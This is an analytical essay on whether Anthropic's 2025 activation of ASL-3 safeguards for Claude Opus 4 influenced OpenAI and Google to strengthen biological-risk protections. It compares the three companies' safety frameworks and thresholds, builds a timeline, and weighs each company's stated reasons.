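# Did Anthropic's ASL-3 activation lead OpenAI and Google to strengthen their biological safeguards?

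## What the three companies did in 2025, and what would count as influence

Developers of large AI models test them before release for the help they could give someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They mostly have in mind a person with some scientific training and no experience of weapons work, who might use a model as a patient tutor through a long process that is easy to get wrong. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put stricter safeguards around a new model because of this risk, and they did so within eleven weeks of one another:

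- On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model.
- On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and does research in many steps, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.
- On 1 August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that works on several hypotheses in parallel, and reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.
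- On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated it as High too.

Anthropic acted first, exactly eight weeks before the next company. That order is the reason to suspect that its example influenced the other two. But companies with similar models and rules could also have taken the same step one after another without paying much attention to each other. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what each company had already promised.

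### Where each company drew the line

All three companies acted under frameworks they had written themselves. On the day of Anthropic's release, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Under each framework, the company names a capability that would make an unprotected model dangerous, tests new models for it, and commits to having certain protections in place if a model reaches it.

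Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and remained in force until a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind issued version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025 and replaced it in September (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). So OpenAI and Google had both settled the thresholds they would apply in summer 2025 before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

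Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) define the biological threshold in these terms:

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
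| Help with what | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Dual-use scientific protocols, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event |
| How much help | "Significant" | "Meaningful" | "Significant" |
| Compared with what | Online resources as they were in 2023 | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Working without generative AI |
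| What the company must then do | Apply the ASL-3 standards for deployment and for security | Meet its High standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before external release | Approve a safety case (a reasoned argument that safeguards reduce the risk enough) before general release; secure the model against theft |

One model could plausibly meet all three definitions, but their differences matter when comparing the companies' decisions. One difference is the baseline, the tools a novice is assumed to have without the model. The poorer those tools, the more of the novice's success is attributed to the model. OpenAI and Google chose baselines that exclude today's chatbots. Anthropic assumes an attacker with funding, up to a year, and the internet as it was in 2023, and concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. None of the baselines is updated as other companies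 release better models, so a model cannot fall below a threshold merely because a rival's model offers the same help.

The three companies also differ in scope. OpenAI covers biology and chemistry, uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, and keeps nuclear and radiological risk in a separate category for further research. Anthropic and Google cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, although Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers (separate models that read prompts and answers and block forbidden ones) covered only biological weapons.

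None of the three companies quantified how much help a model would have to give. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but what counts as "meaningful" assistance remains a matter of judgement. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that concern it. Its published wording is also slightly inconsistent. The summary of its policy refers to helping people create or obtain *and* deploy weapons, while the detailed definition has "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". A model that could help a novice produce a weapon but not deploy it would meet the detailed definition but arguably not the one in the summary.

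### What happens when the tests are unclear

The frameworks differ more in their handling of doubt, and doubt is what all three companies had in 2025.

Anthropic's policy lets the company keep a model under the older ASL-2 safeguards only if it makes an affirmative case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic must map the likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, show that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case holds. If it fails, Anthropic acts "as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. In the policy, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but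 the company still cannot rule the risk out to its own satisfaction.

Google has an intermediate stage before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), the point at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Google sets a lower alert threshold on its early-warning tests to indicate that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how near it is to the CCL, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which may include new safeguards or a halt to release. For models that have reached the CCL, the formal procedure is to build a safety case and have a corporate body approve it.

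Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages to reach the early-warning alert level, and that it gave uplift (an advantage over working with other resources) in some stages of some routes to harm. Google did not conclude whether the model had reached the CCL and said that this needed further study. It still added safeguards and prepared an internal safety case, which is more than its framework strictly requires for an alert alone.

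Press coverage blurred the distinction between an alert threshold and a critical capability level (CCL). The Decoder wrote that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which a reader could easily take to mean the CCL. Models can meet an alert threshold for some time without reaching a CCL. In cybersecurity, Google had already recorded an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Deep Think met the same alert, but Google still judged that neither of its cyber CCLs had been reached.

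OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent its High designation as a precaution. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is how it defines High.

None of the three companies, then, had established that a model crossed its own biological threshold. Each resolved an open question in favour of more protection and called the decision "precautionary". The shared word may not reflect Anthropic's influence, since it is the ordinary English word for acting before proof. It matters more that each company had discretion. A company that has measured a clear crossing has little room to be influenced, but one with ambiguous results has to decide how cautious to be, and a competitor's recent choice could affect that decision.

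### Anthropic's decision

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it judged the model far enough below the capability threshold that ASL-2 protections were sufficient. But it noticed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work (exercises that stand in for the dangerous steps) and expected that later models would soon approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that after the launch, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and that it expected to have to refine them in use, so it wanted to start early.

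Opus 4 then did clearly better in testing than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, improved more modestly. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, but could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

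Anthropic says it had planned to apply ASL-3 early regardless of the results. It also says its own rule required the standard once it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. These accounts are compatible, and the first is in some ways more relevant to the question of influence because it means that Anthropic set out to be early. Anthropic noted that its policy allows it to deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs.

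The announcement, in a phrase quoted by Obsolete, called the step a "precautionary and provisional action". It was provisional because Anthropic would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model fell short of the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had also concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. ASL-3 combines deployment safeguards, chiefly classifiers, against misuse by customers with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any safeguards.

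### The complaint that Anthropic had moved its own line

Critics objected that Anthropic had altered its commitments shortly before it had to honour them. They had two changes in mind.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never run models at one level without knowing what the next required. Obsolete reported that the company had now released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, with capability thresholds defined separately. Anthropic later added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but replied that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", and that the current policy lacked them.

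Anthropic had disclosed the change, though not prominently. Its changelog entry for 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release, said it had dropped the commitment to define evaluations for the next level in advance. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels and that the old rule added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The spokesperson responded to the criticism that a company can rewrite such promises at will by telling Obsolete that changes follow a defined process. The board of directors must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission.

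A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried the same article under the title *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, questioned whether a promise that took effect on *reaching* ASL-3 applied at all, since Anthropic had said it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having determined that it was one. Read literally, perhaps the promise did not apply, but a promise that lapses whenever the company acts out of caution would not have been worth much.

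The other change came on 14 May, eight days before the release, and it narrowed the security half of ASL-3. Until then, the standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and every "sophisticated insider", which Anthropic defines as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Another commenter under the Forum's copy of the article said that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements, and a reply called this the more significant walkback of the two. Anthropic described the revision as minor. It argued that the biological scenarios behind the threshold involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft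 by one of a relatively small number of employees.

That argument is reasonable for biology. The timing still looks bad, because a company that found it could not meet its standard would have made the same edit in the same week, and outsiders cannot check whether that happened. But neither change affected the deployment safeguards, the half of ASL-3 that the critics did not object to. If OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic's example on biological misuse, they most likely drew on those safeguards.

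### Three ways to explain the sequence

The *influence explanation* is that Anthropic's example changed whether, when or how OpenAI and Google acted. Anthropic wanted this effect. It wrote that its approach to risk should be "exportable" and that by sharing it, it aimed "to set a new industry standard". When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it hoped its detailed report would help others in the industry who were attempting similar protections.

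There is also reason to think that OpenAI and Google were watching Anthropic, because all three companies had written their rivals' behaviour into their own rules. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google stated that its adoption of the protocols in its framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses only let the company relax when a competitor is careless, while Google's can also give it a reason to adopt safeguards when competitors do. If Google's willingness to adopt safeguards depended partly on others doing the same, then Anthropic's release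 in May removed one argument for waiting, which is a weaker but probably more common kind of influence than imitation.

The *capability explanation* requires no contact between the companies. They were building similar models at a similar pace, had set similar thresholds, and got near them at about the same time. Anthropic had expected to get close to its threshold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April OpenAI wrote that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", and before releasing ChatGPT Agent it said that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. But nobody had established that any of the models had crossed a threshold, so this explanation has to account for all three companies resolving their doubts the same way within one summer, as well as for their models improving together.

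The *shared-pressure explanation* is that common outside pressures led all three companies to strengthen their safeguards. The companies drew on some of the same specialists, took part in the same industry discussions and answered to the same governments. All three companies' papers mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts at a meeting the Forum organised, OpenAI named the Forum as a source of feedback on risk, and Google cited its guidance on writing a safety framework. If the same experts gave each company the same advice that spring, Anthropic may simply have been the first to act on it.

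These explanations can all be partly true. A model's test results may force the question, outside experts may shape how a company reads them, and a rival's example may settle what it then does. It helps to split the influence claim into separate questions, each with its own imagined alternative in which Anthropic releases Opus 4 under its old safeguards:

- *Whether* OpenAI and Google would have strengthened their biological safeguards at all. Their frameworks already committed them to act at the threshold. According to Fortune, OpenAI's April revision allowed it to release high-risk models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, which is the route ChatGPT Agent took in July. To say that Anthropic made the difference here, one has to believe that OpenAI or Google would otherwise have gone back on a written commitment.
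- *When* they would have done so. With ambiguous results a company can act on this model or wait for the next, and still claim to be keeping its word. A rival's example has the most room to operate here.
- *How* they would have done it: which layers of protection, how strict, and how much to publish. Influence on design is the easiest kind to trace, because details leave marks that dates do not.

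Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, and activated them in May 2025. Any of these steps could have affected a competitor. In April 2025, before the activation, OpenAI said in a footnote to its framework that its adoption of two kinds of internal report "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy. Anthropic later claimed that its policy had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards. Both statements are about the policy, so neither is evidence of what the 22 May activation did.

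If one explanation were the whole story, this is roughly what one would expect to find:

| Kind of evidence | Influence | Capability | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | OpenAI and Google change course after 22 May, with little sign of the same plans beforehand | Warnings and preparations predate 22 May, and each step follows the company's own test results | Steps cluster around an outside event, such as a deadline, a law or a new warning from experts |
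| Stated reasons | Mentions of Anthropic, of ASL-3 or of what rivals now do | Mentions of the company's own tests and thresholds | Mentions of common evaluators, industry bodies, commitments or governments |
| Test scores | Safeguards go on at scores that the same company had earlier let pass | Scores rise markedly in the model that triggers the step, to similar levels across companies | The same outside tests, read in the same way, at all three companies |
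| Safeguard design | Particular features that Anthropic published first reappear elsewhere, including ones that were not the only sensible choice | The same broad layers, because the problem is the same, with details that differ by product | Features that match guidance from a common outside source |
| Other developers | Companies that compete closely with Anthropic follow, even with somewhat weaker models | Companies with equally capable models act, and those with weaker models do not | Companies under the same commitments or laws act, and those outside them do not |

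Some rows are stronger evidence than others. Every column is consistent with Anthropic going first, so dates help only where they show what OpenAI and Google were preparing before 22 May. If a company's stated reasons credit a competitor, they are worth believing, but few companies want to give that credit, so silence is only weak evidence against influence. Test scores are the most direct evidence about *when*, because they could show a company becoming more cautious at a level of capability it had previously accepted. Even that would not settle the matter alone, because advice from a shared expert could cause the same shift, and the dates of that advice are mostly not public.

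## Evidence from the order of events

The order of events is useful mainly because it shows what OpenAI and Google had already announced or built by 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The table lists the main public steps from October 2024 to August 2025 and how many days before or after that release each one came.

| Date | Company | Step | Days from 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards and said it was building them | 219 before |
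| 4 February 2025 | Google | Issued version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework | 107 before |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 and warned that later models might need ASL-3 | About 90 before |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI | Warned that its models were close to High in biology | 86 before |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework | 37 before |
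| April 2025 | OpenAI | Released o3 and o4-mini below High, with a new biological monitor | About 35 before |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the security half of ASL-3 | 8 before |
| 20 May 2025 | Google | Reportedly said at its I/O event that it was holding Deep Think back for more safety evaluation | 2 before |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | 0 |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI | Published a post saying that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology | 27 after |
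| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High | 56 after |
| 1 August 2025 | Google | Released Deep Think and reported a CBRN alert | 71 after |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5 and treated it as High | 77 after |

The short gaps after 22 May are about what the release schedules would produce anyway. Companies mostly settle a model's risk level when they are about to launch it, so a company that wants to respond to a rival (or to its own test results) usually has to wait for its next launch. The table contains four OpenAI launches or system cards that came with a biological risk level, spread over 163 days. They came 54 days apart on average, so a wait of 56 days is unremarkable. OpenAI's change from judging its April models to be below High to judging its July model to be High still needs explaining.

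### OpenAI's warnings in February and April

OpenAI gave its first clear warning 86 days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, a longer gap than the one between ASL-3 and GPT-5. The warning appeared in the *deep research system card*, which describes OpenAI's tests and safeguards for a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The tool ran on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI rated the tool's CBRN risk as Medium, but wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected models to cross that line "in the near future", and said it was increasing its investment in safeguards and developing harder tests in preparation.

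Medium was the highest risk score at which OpenAI's rules then allowed it to deploy a model, after taking mitigations into account. If a more capable successor scored higher, it would have needed safeguards good enough to bring its score back down to Medium before OpenAI could sell it. This gave the company a commercial reason to start building those safeguards in February, regardless of what Anthropic did.

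In the April revision of its framework, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and defined High by a model's capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a High model's safeguards are good enough for release and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. This process, which OpenAI later used to release ChatGPT Agent, was therefore in place 37 days before Anthropic's release. OpenAI also promised in April to begin work on safeguards whenever a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It had said in February that its models were already at that point.

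OpenAI first used the new framework to assess o3 and o4-mini. It repeated the February warning almost word for word, and its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached High, so the framework did not require a report on their safeguards. Before release, OpenAI still installed a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats, and tested it on conversations from about a thousand hours of red teaming (deliberate attempts to get forbidden answers). OpenAI said it relied on additional human monitoring to catch attackers who changed tactics after being blocked. It also gave an early version of its safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

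None of this can have been a reaction to Anthropic's ASL-3 activation on 22 May, and it does not depend on OpenAI's later memory of its motives, so it is stronger evidence than a claim from July.

OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts" in biology and chemistry. That would mean the work began before mid-July 2024, earlier than Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3. But OpenAI had an interest in presenting the work as long-standing, and "efforts" is a vague term.

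OpenAI's warnings did not commit it to a date or a particular model. It described its models as "on the cusp" in February and again in April, and in July it used the same phrase for the models that preceded ChatGPT Agent. Its decision on safeguards changed during those five months, although its public description barely did. Anthropic's release came between the April and July launches, as it would have to if it tipped the decision.

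On 18 June, almost four weeks after Anthropic's release, OpenAI still placed o3 below High, which counts against a quick effect. If Anthropic's ASL-3 activation had led OpenAI to read ambiguous results more cautiously, the easiest response would have been to relabel o3, which already had early versions of the safeguards. This evidence is only modest, because relabelling would also have embarrassed OpenAI by implying that the April decision was wrong.

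OpenAI continued to warn about future models. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's new precautions alongside OpenAI's warning, but as background that the reporter added. This shows that the reporter connected the two events within a month, but not that OpenAI did.

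### Google's preparations

There is less public evidence about Google. If the report of its I/O remark is accurate, Google had already decided to test Deep Think further two days before Anthropic's release, so the extra testing cannot have been a response to it. But Google had another ten weeks to decide whether to add safeguards, and Anthropic's release could have influenced that decision.

In its model card of 1 August, Google wrote that its mitigations followed the principles in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper its own researchers had published in April 2025. Google also said that its protection of model weights already met the standard its framework requires at the CBRN threshold, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. So Google had a general approach to misuse before 22 May, and by August it needed no new security level for this launch.

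Google did not say when it began the more specific work. Internal and outside experts mapped the difficult steps in an attack, Google set up automated monitoring backed by human review, and eight internal and seven external experts probed the model. Some of this could easily have happened in June and July. It is therefore plausible that Google was already strengthening its safeguards before Anthropic's activation, but the evidence is much weaker than for OpenAI, which had a biological monitor running in April.

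### Why 22 May is not a clean starting point

Anthropic's example predates 22 May, so preparations that OpenAI and Google made before that day are not evidence against its influence. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of protection: controls on who gets access, classifiers that filter conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It called the descriptions non-binding, said its teams were already building the safeguards, and hoped the plans would be useful to "organizations working on similar systems".

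Early in 2025, Anthropic's researchers published work on Constitutional Classifiers, the filtering system that the company later used for ASL-3. The February warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed, and Anthropic referred back to it when it activated ASL-3. Anyone at OpenAI or Google who followed these publications could have known what Anthropic intended to build and that it might soon activate it. A company that wanted to keep pace had reason to start before Anthropic acted, so OpenAI's April monitor could in principle be a response to the October plans.

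In its framework that spring, OpenAI credited Anthropic in a footnote about internal reports, and said in the next footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI was evidently reading its competitors' policies and was willing to say so, at least on matters of procedure. However, when OpenAI introduced its biological monitor, it compared the monitor to one it had used for image generation in GPT-4o. This suggests the monitor grew out of OpenAI's own earlier work, though OpenAI could still have adapted its own tool because a rival had shown that the problem mattered.

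An earlier starting point makes the influence explanation consistent with the April evidence, but it also changes the proposed cause from the ASL-3 activation to everything Anthropic had published since its first policy in 2023. Dates are a poor test of this broader claim, because almost anything OpenAI or Google did in 2025 came after something Anthropic had written. The February warnings also fit this version poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that month that their next models might cross a biological threshold, and each based the warning on tests of its own models. It is hard to see why either would have needed the other's example to say so.

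### What a company could change in eight weeks

Anthropic activated ASL-3 more than seven months after saying it was building the deployment safeguards. The work could take less time, since for most of that period Anthropic had no model that it thought needed the safeguards, and a follower could copy a published design. Even so, eight weeks would have been very little time for OpenAI to build its own from nothing.

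The July safeguards took a lot of slow work. According to the OpenAI card, the company had worked with biosecurity experts to map how an attacker might use a model, written a taxonomy of dangerous content, and trained the model to follow it. It had also put automated monitoring on all ChatGPT Agent traffic and set up human review that could lead to bans. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the system through four rounds of testing and patching, and the initial work used o3 and an older version of the safeguards. Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs also tried to break the protections. All of them had taken part in earlier biological red teaming of OpenAI's reasoning models.

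Human review is especially hard to set up quickly. By 18 June OpenAI said that it had used its experience with deployed models to "work out the kinks" in its human review process, so it must have been running the process for a while. Reviewers also need to know enough biology to tell an ordinary laboratory question from a worrying one, and OpenAI noted that people with both biological and adversarial-testing expertise are scarce. A company that already has a review team can start relying on it earlier than planned, but creating one is much harder.

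Other parts of the July launch could have changed within eight weeks, or even within a few days:

- *The label.* The Safety Advisory Group could recommend treating a model as High on evidence that it had previously found insufficient.
- *The launch.* OpenAI could delay a release, limit who could use it, or switch off some features.
- *The strictness.* Engineers could make an existing monitor flag more conversations, at the price of blocking more legitimate ones.
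- *Extra testing.* FAR.AI, an outside safety research group, did its 40 hours of tests on ChatGPT Agent within two weeks.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July before the whole package was ready. It was still building a programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. This is consistent with OpenAI already having the main protections and choosing when to call them sufficient.

OpenAI could have considered ASL-3 when making that choice under its own rules. Its April framework has the Safety Advisory Group take into account other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence about their safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was an obvious candidate, although Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed any threshold. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered Anthropic's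 release.

Any effect on timing may also have been small. Given its warnings since February, OpenAI would probably have treated GPT-5 as High anyway. If so, Anthropic's example could have brought OpenAI's first High designation forward by at most 21 days, the time between ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

The order of events rules out the idea that OpenAI began building biological safeguards because Anthropic activated ASL-3, since OpenAI had a working monitor about five weeks earlier. The activation could still have slightly influenced the label, the launch or the strictness of the safeguards, and Anthropic's earlier publications could have had a slower influence. The dates rule out less for Google because little of its preparation has a public date. They also don't separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of other events that summer, such as the European Union's publication of its code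 of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July, a week before ChatGPT Agent launched.

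## Evidence from the companies' own explanations

Anthropic has publicly claimed some influence over its rivals, though less than one might expect. In February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a heavily revised third version and published an assessment of what the old policy had achieved.

### Anthropic's claim of credit

Anthropic recalled that in 2023 it had hoped the policy would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards and adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when its models reached a dangerous threshold, it could add safeguards itself and then use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic thinks the race to the top happened to some extent, but the persuasion mostly failed.

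As evidence for the race to the top, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. This argument rests only on timing, and Google took somewhat longer than that wording suggests. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and Google released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework eight months later, in May 2024. A large company could plausibly notice a rival's policy and write its own in that time, but many other things could also have prompted Google to act. Anthropic does not cite anyone at either company who credits its policy.

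Anthropic then adds that some companies have built bioweapon-related classifiers "in a similar vein" to its ASL-3 defences. It claims only a resemblance, without saying which companies it means, when they built the classifiers, or whether they would have acted differently without ASL-3. Two companies trying to stop a chatbot from helping a bioweapons maker would probably build similar classifiers even if neither had heard of the other. The sentence does come straight after the claim about frameworks, in a list of the policy's successes, so a reader could easily take it as another example of encouragement, and Anthropic may have meant it that way without saying so.

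Anthropic had good reason to claim that ASL-3 had influenced its competitors. It had wanted to set an industry standard, and in February 2026 it was also giving up parts of the old policy, which would be easier to defend if the policy had already done some good. It named OpenAI and Google DeepMind when discussing frameworks but named no company when discussing classifiers. If Anthropic had known of a clear case in which ASL-3 changed a competitor's decision, this would have been the obvious place to mention it. It may have omitted such a case out of tact or because it learned of the case in confidence. Still, the modesty of its claim is slight evidence that the activation did not have a large and visible effect.

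Anthropic's failure to persuade the industry also counts against the idea that its ASL-3 activation influenced OpenAI and Google. It had expected to have proof to show other companies when its models reached a threshold. Instead, it found that its models had clearly approached a threshold, but that the science of testing could not settle whether they had passed it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway in May 2025, but concedes that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by everyone else. It could therefore offer competitors an example to follow, but not a finding that should have alarmed them. Anthropic does say that there was "some of this effect", but gives no instance.

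Anthropic's example could still have influenced competitors by showing that the safeguards were practical. Anthropic reports that it could put ASL-3 in place alone and with a reasonable burden on the company, but doubts that this will hold for higher levels. A competitor worried that classifiers would annoy its customers could have been partly reassured by watching Anthropic use them. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent only eight weeks after ASL-3 was activated, and could have observed Anthropic's experience only from outside.

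The adviser who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, writing in a personal capacity, mostly emphasized its effects inside the company. According to the adviser, Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak on biological and chemical weapons than they would have been without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Many teams then had to cooperate. Some had to fit the classifiers into the live product and keep running costs low, while others handled complaints about blocked requests, ruled on exemptions, and made sure that partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. Several of these teams had other priorities, and a published goal that the leadership supported made it easier to get their help.

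This is believable, and it somewhat weakens the influence explanation. If a company's own written policy can lead it to build classifiers when no competitor has deployed the same package, then OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could have done the same for OpenAI. Anthropic could still deserve indirect credit if its 2023 policy led OpenAI to write the framework, which then led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. But Anthropic would deserve that credit even if it had not activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

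### OpenAI's reasons, from June to August

OpenAI explained its approach to biological risk three times in seven weeks, and its reasons shifted each time.

In its post of 18 June, OpenAI argued mainly that the stakes were too high to wait for certainty. It admitted that its tests rely on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. It was planning laboratory studies of whether novices do better at harmless stand-in tasks with a model's help, but it did not want to wait for the results, and it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI made this argument four weeks before it had a model to apply it to.

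By then, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had also reviewed the approach, and engineers had put early versions of the whole plan into several current models, including o3. OpenAI did not date the committee's review, so it could have come before or after Anthropic's release. Even if it came after, staff had probably begun the plan earlier, because the o3 monitor dates from April and four weeks is little time to draft a plan from scratch and have a board committee review it.

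In the post, published less than a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI credited several outside organizations, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its British counterpart the AI Security Institute, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, with which it had studied the use of AI in laboratories. It did not mention Anthropic. Its only remark about other developers was that "not all organizations will take the same precautions", which it used to argue for defences outside AI, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company would probably write this whatever it privately thought of Anthropic, but the remark does not acknowledge that a competitor had acted first.

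Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in an interview that detection of misuse should reach "near perfection", since even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, told Axios that the models' growing power showed how important it was for the United States to lead the worldwide build-out of AI. In the remarks Axios printed, neither gave a competitor's safeguards as a reason for OpenAI's.

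By July OpenAI had a model to launch, ChatGPT Agent, and it made a different argument. The model was a modest improvement on earlier ones that had been "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI reasoned in the system card that each recent gain might look minor on its own, but that enough of them must at some point bring a model to the High threshold. It treated the launch as High to avoid missing that point by assessing each gain separately, and its Safety Advisory Group had also recommended the High designation.

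The argument is sensible, because a company that asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last can keep answering no while the danger grows. But it does not explain why OpenAI acted on it with this particular model. OpenAI could have made the same argument for o3 in April, when it already thought its models were on the cusp, or later for GPT-5, so something else must have decided the timing. OpenAI may have been swayed by the agent's ability to search and combine many sources, which outside testers thought would be useful to an attacker, or by finally having its safeguards ready. Anthropic's example may also have played a part. OpenAI's stated reason is consistent with that possibility but provides no positive evidence for it.

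In a social media post quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*), Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, put the case more strongly than the card did. He thought that in 2024 one could perhaps still say that models only repeated what a search engine would find, but that this was "definitely not true today". He could not be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

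Barak gives the simplest version of the capability explanation, that the precautions had to change because the models changed between 2024 and 2025. His account deserves some weight because staff posts usually go through less editing than a system card. But he was also defending a product launch the day after it happened, and Nolan chose which of his words to print.

OpenAI's explanation shifted again in August, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card's introduction applies the July statement almost word for word to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within the GPT-5 system, again citing a lack of definitive evidence and a "precautionary approach". The statement begins "Similarly to ChatGPT agent", so the precedent OpenAI cites is its own. OpenAI gave another reason in the card's biology section. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High, and that it was treating the launch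 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

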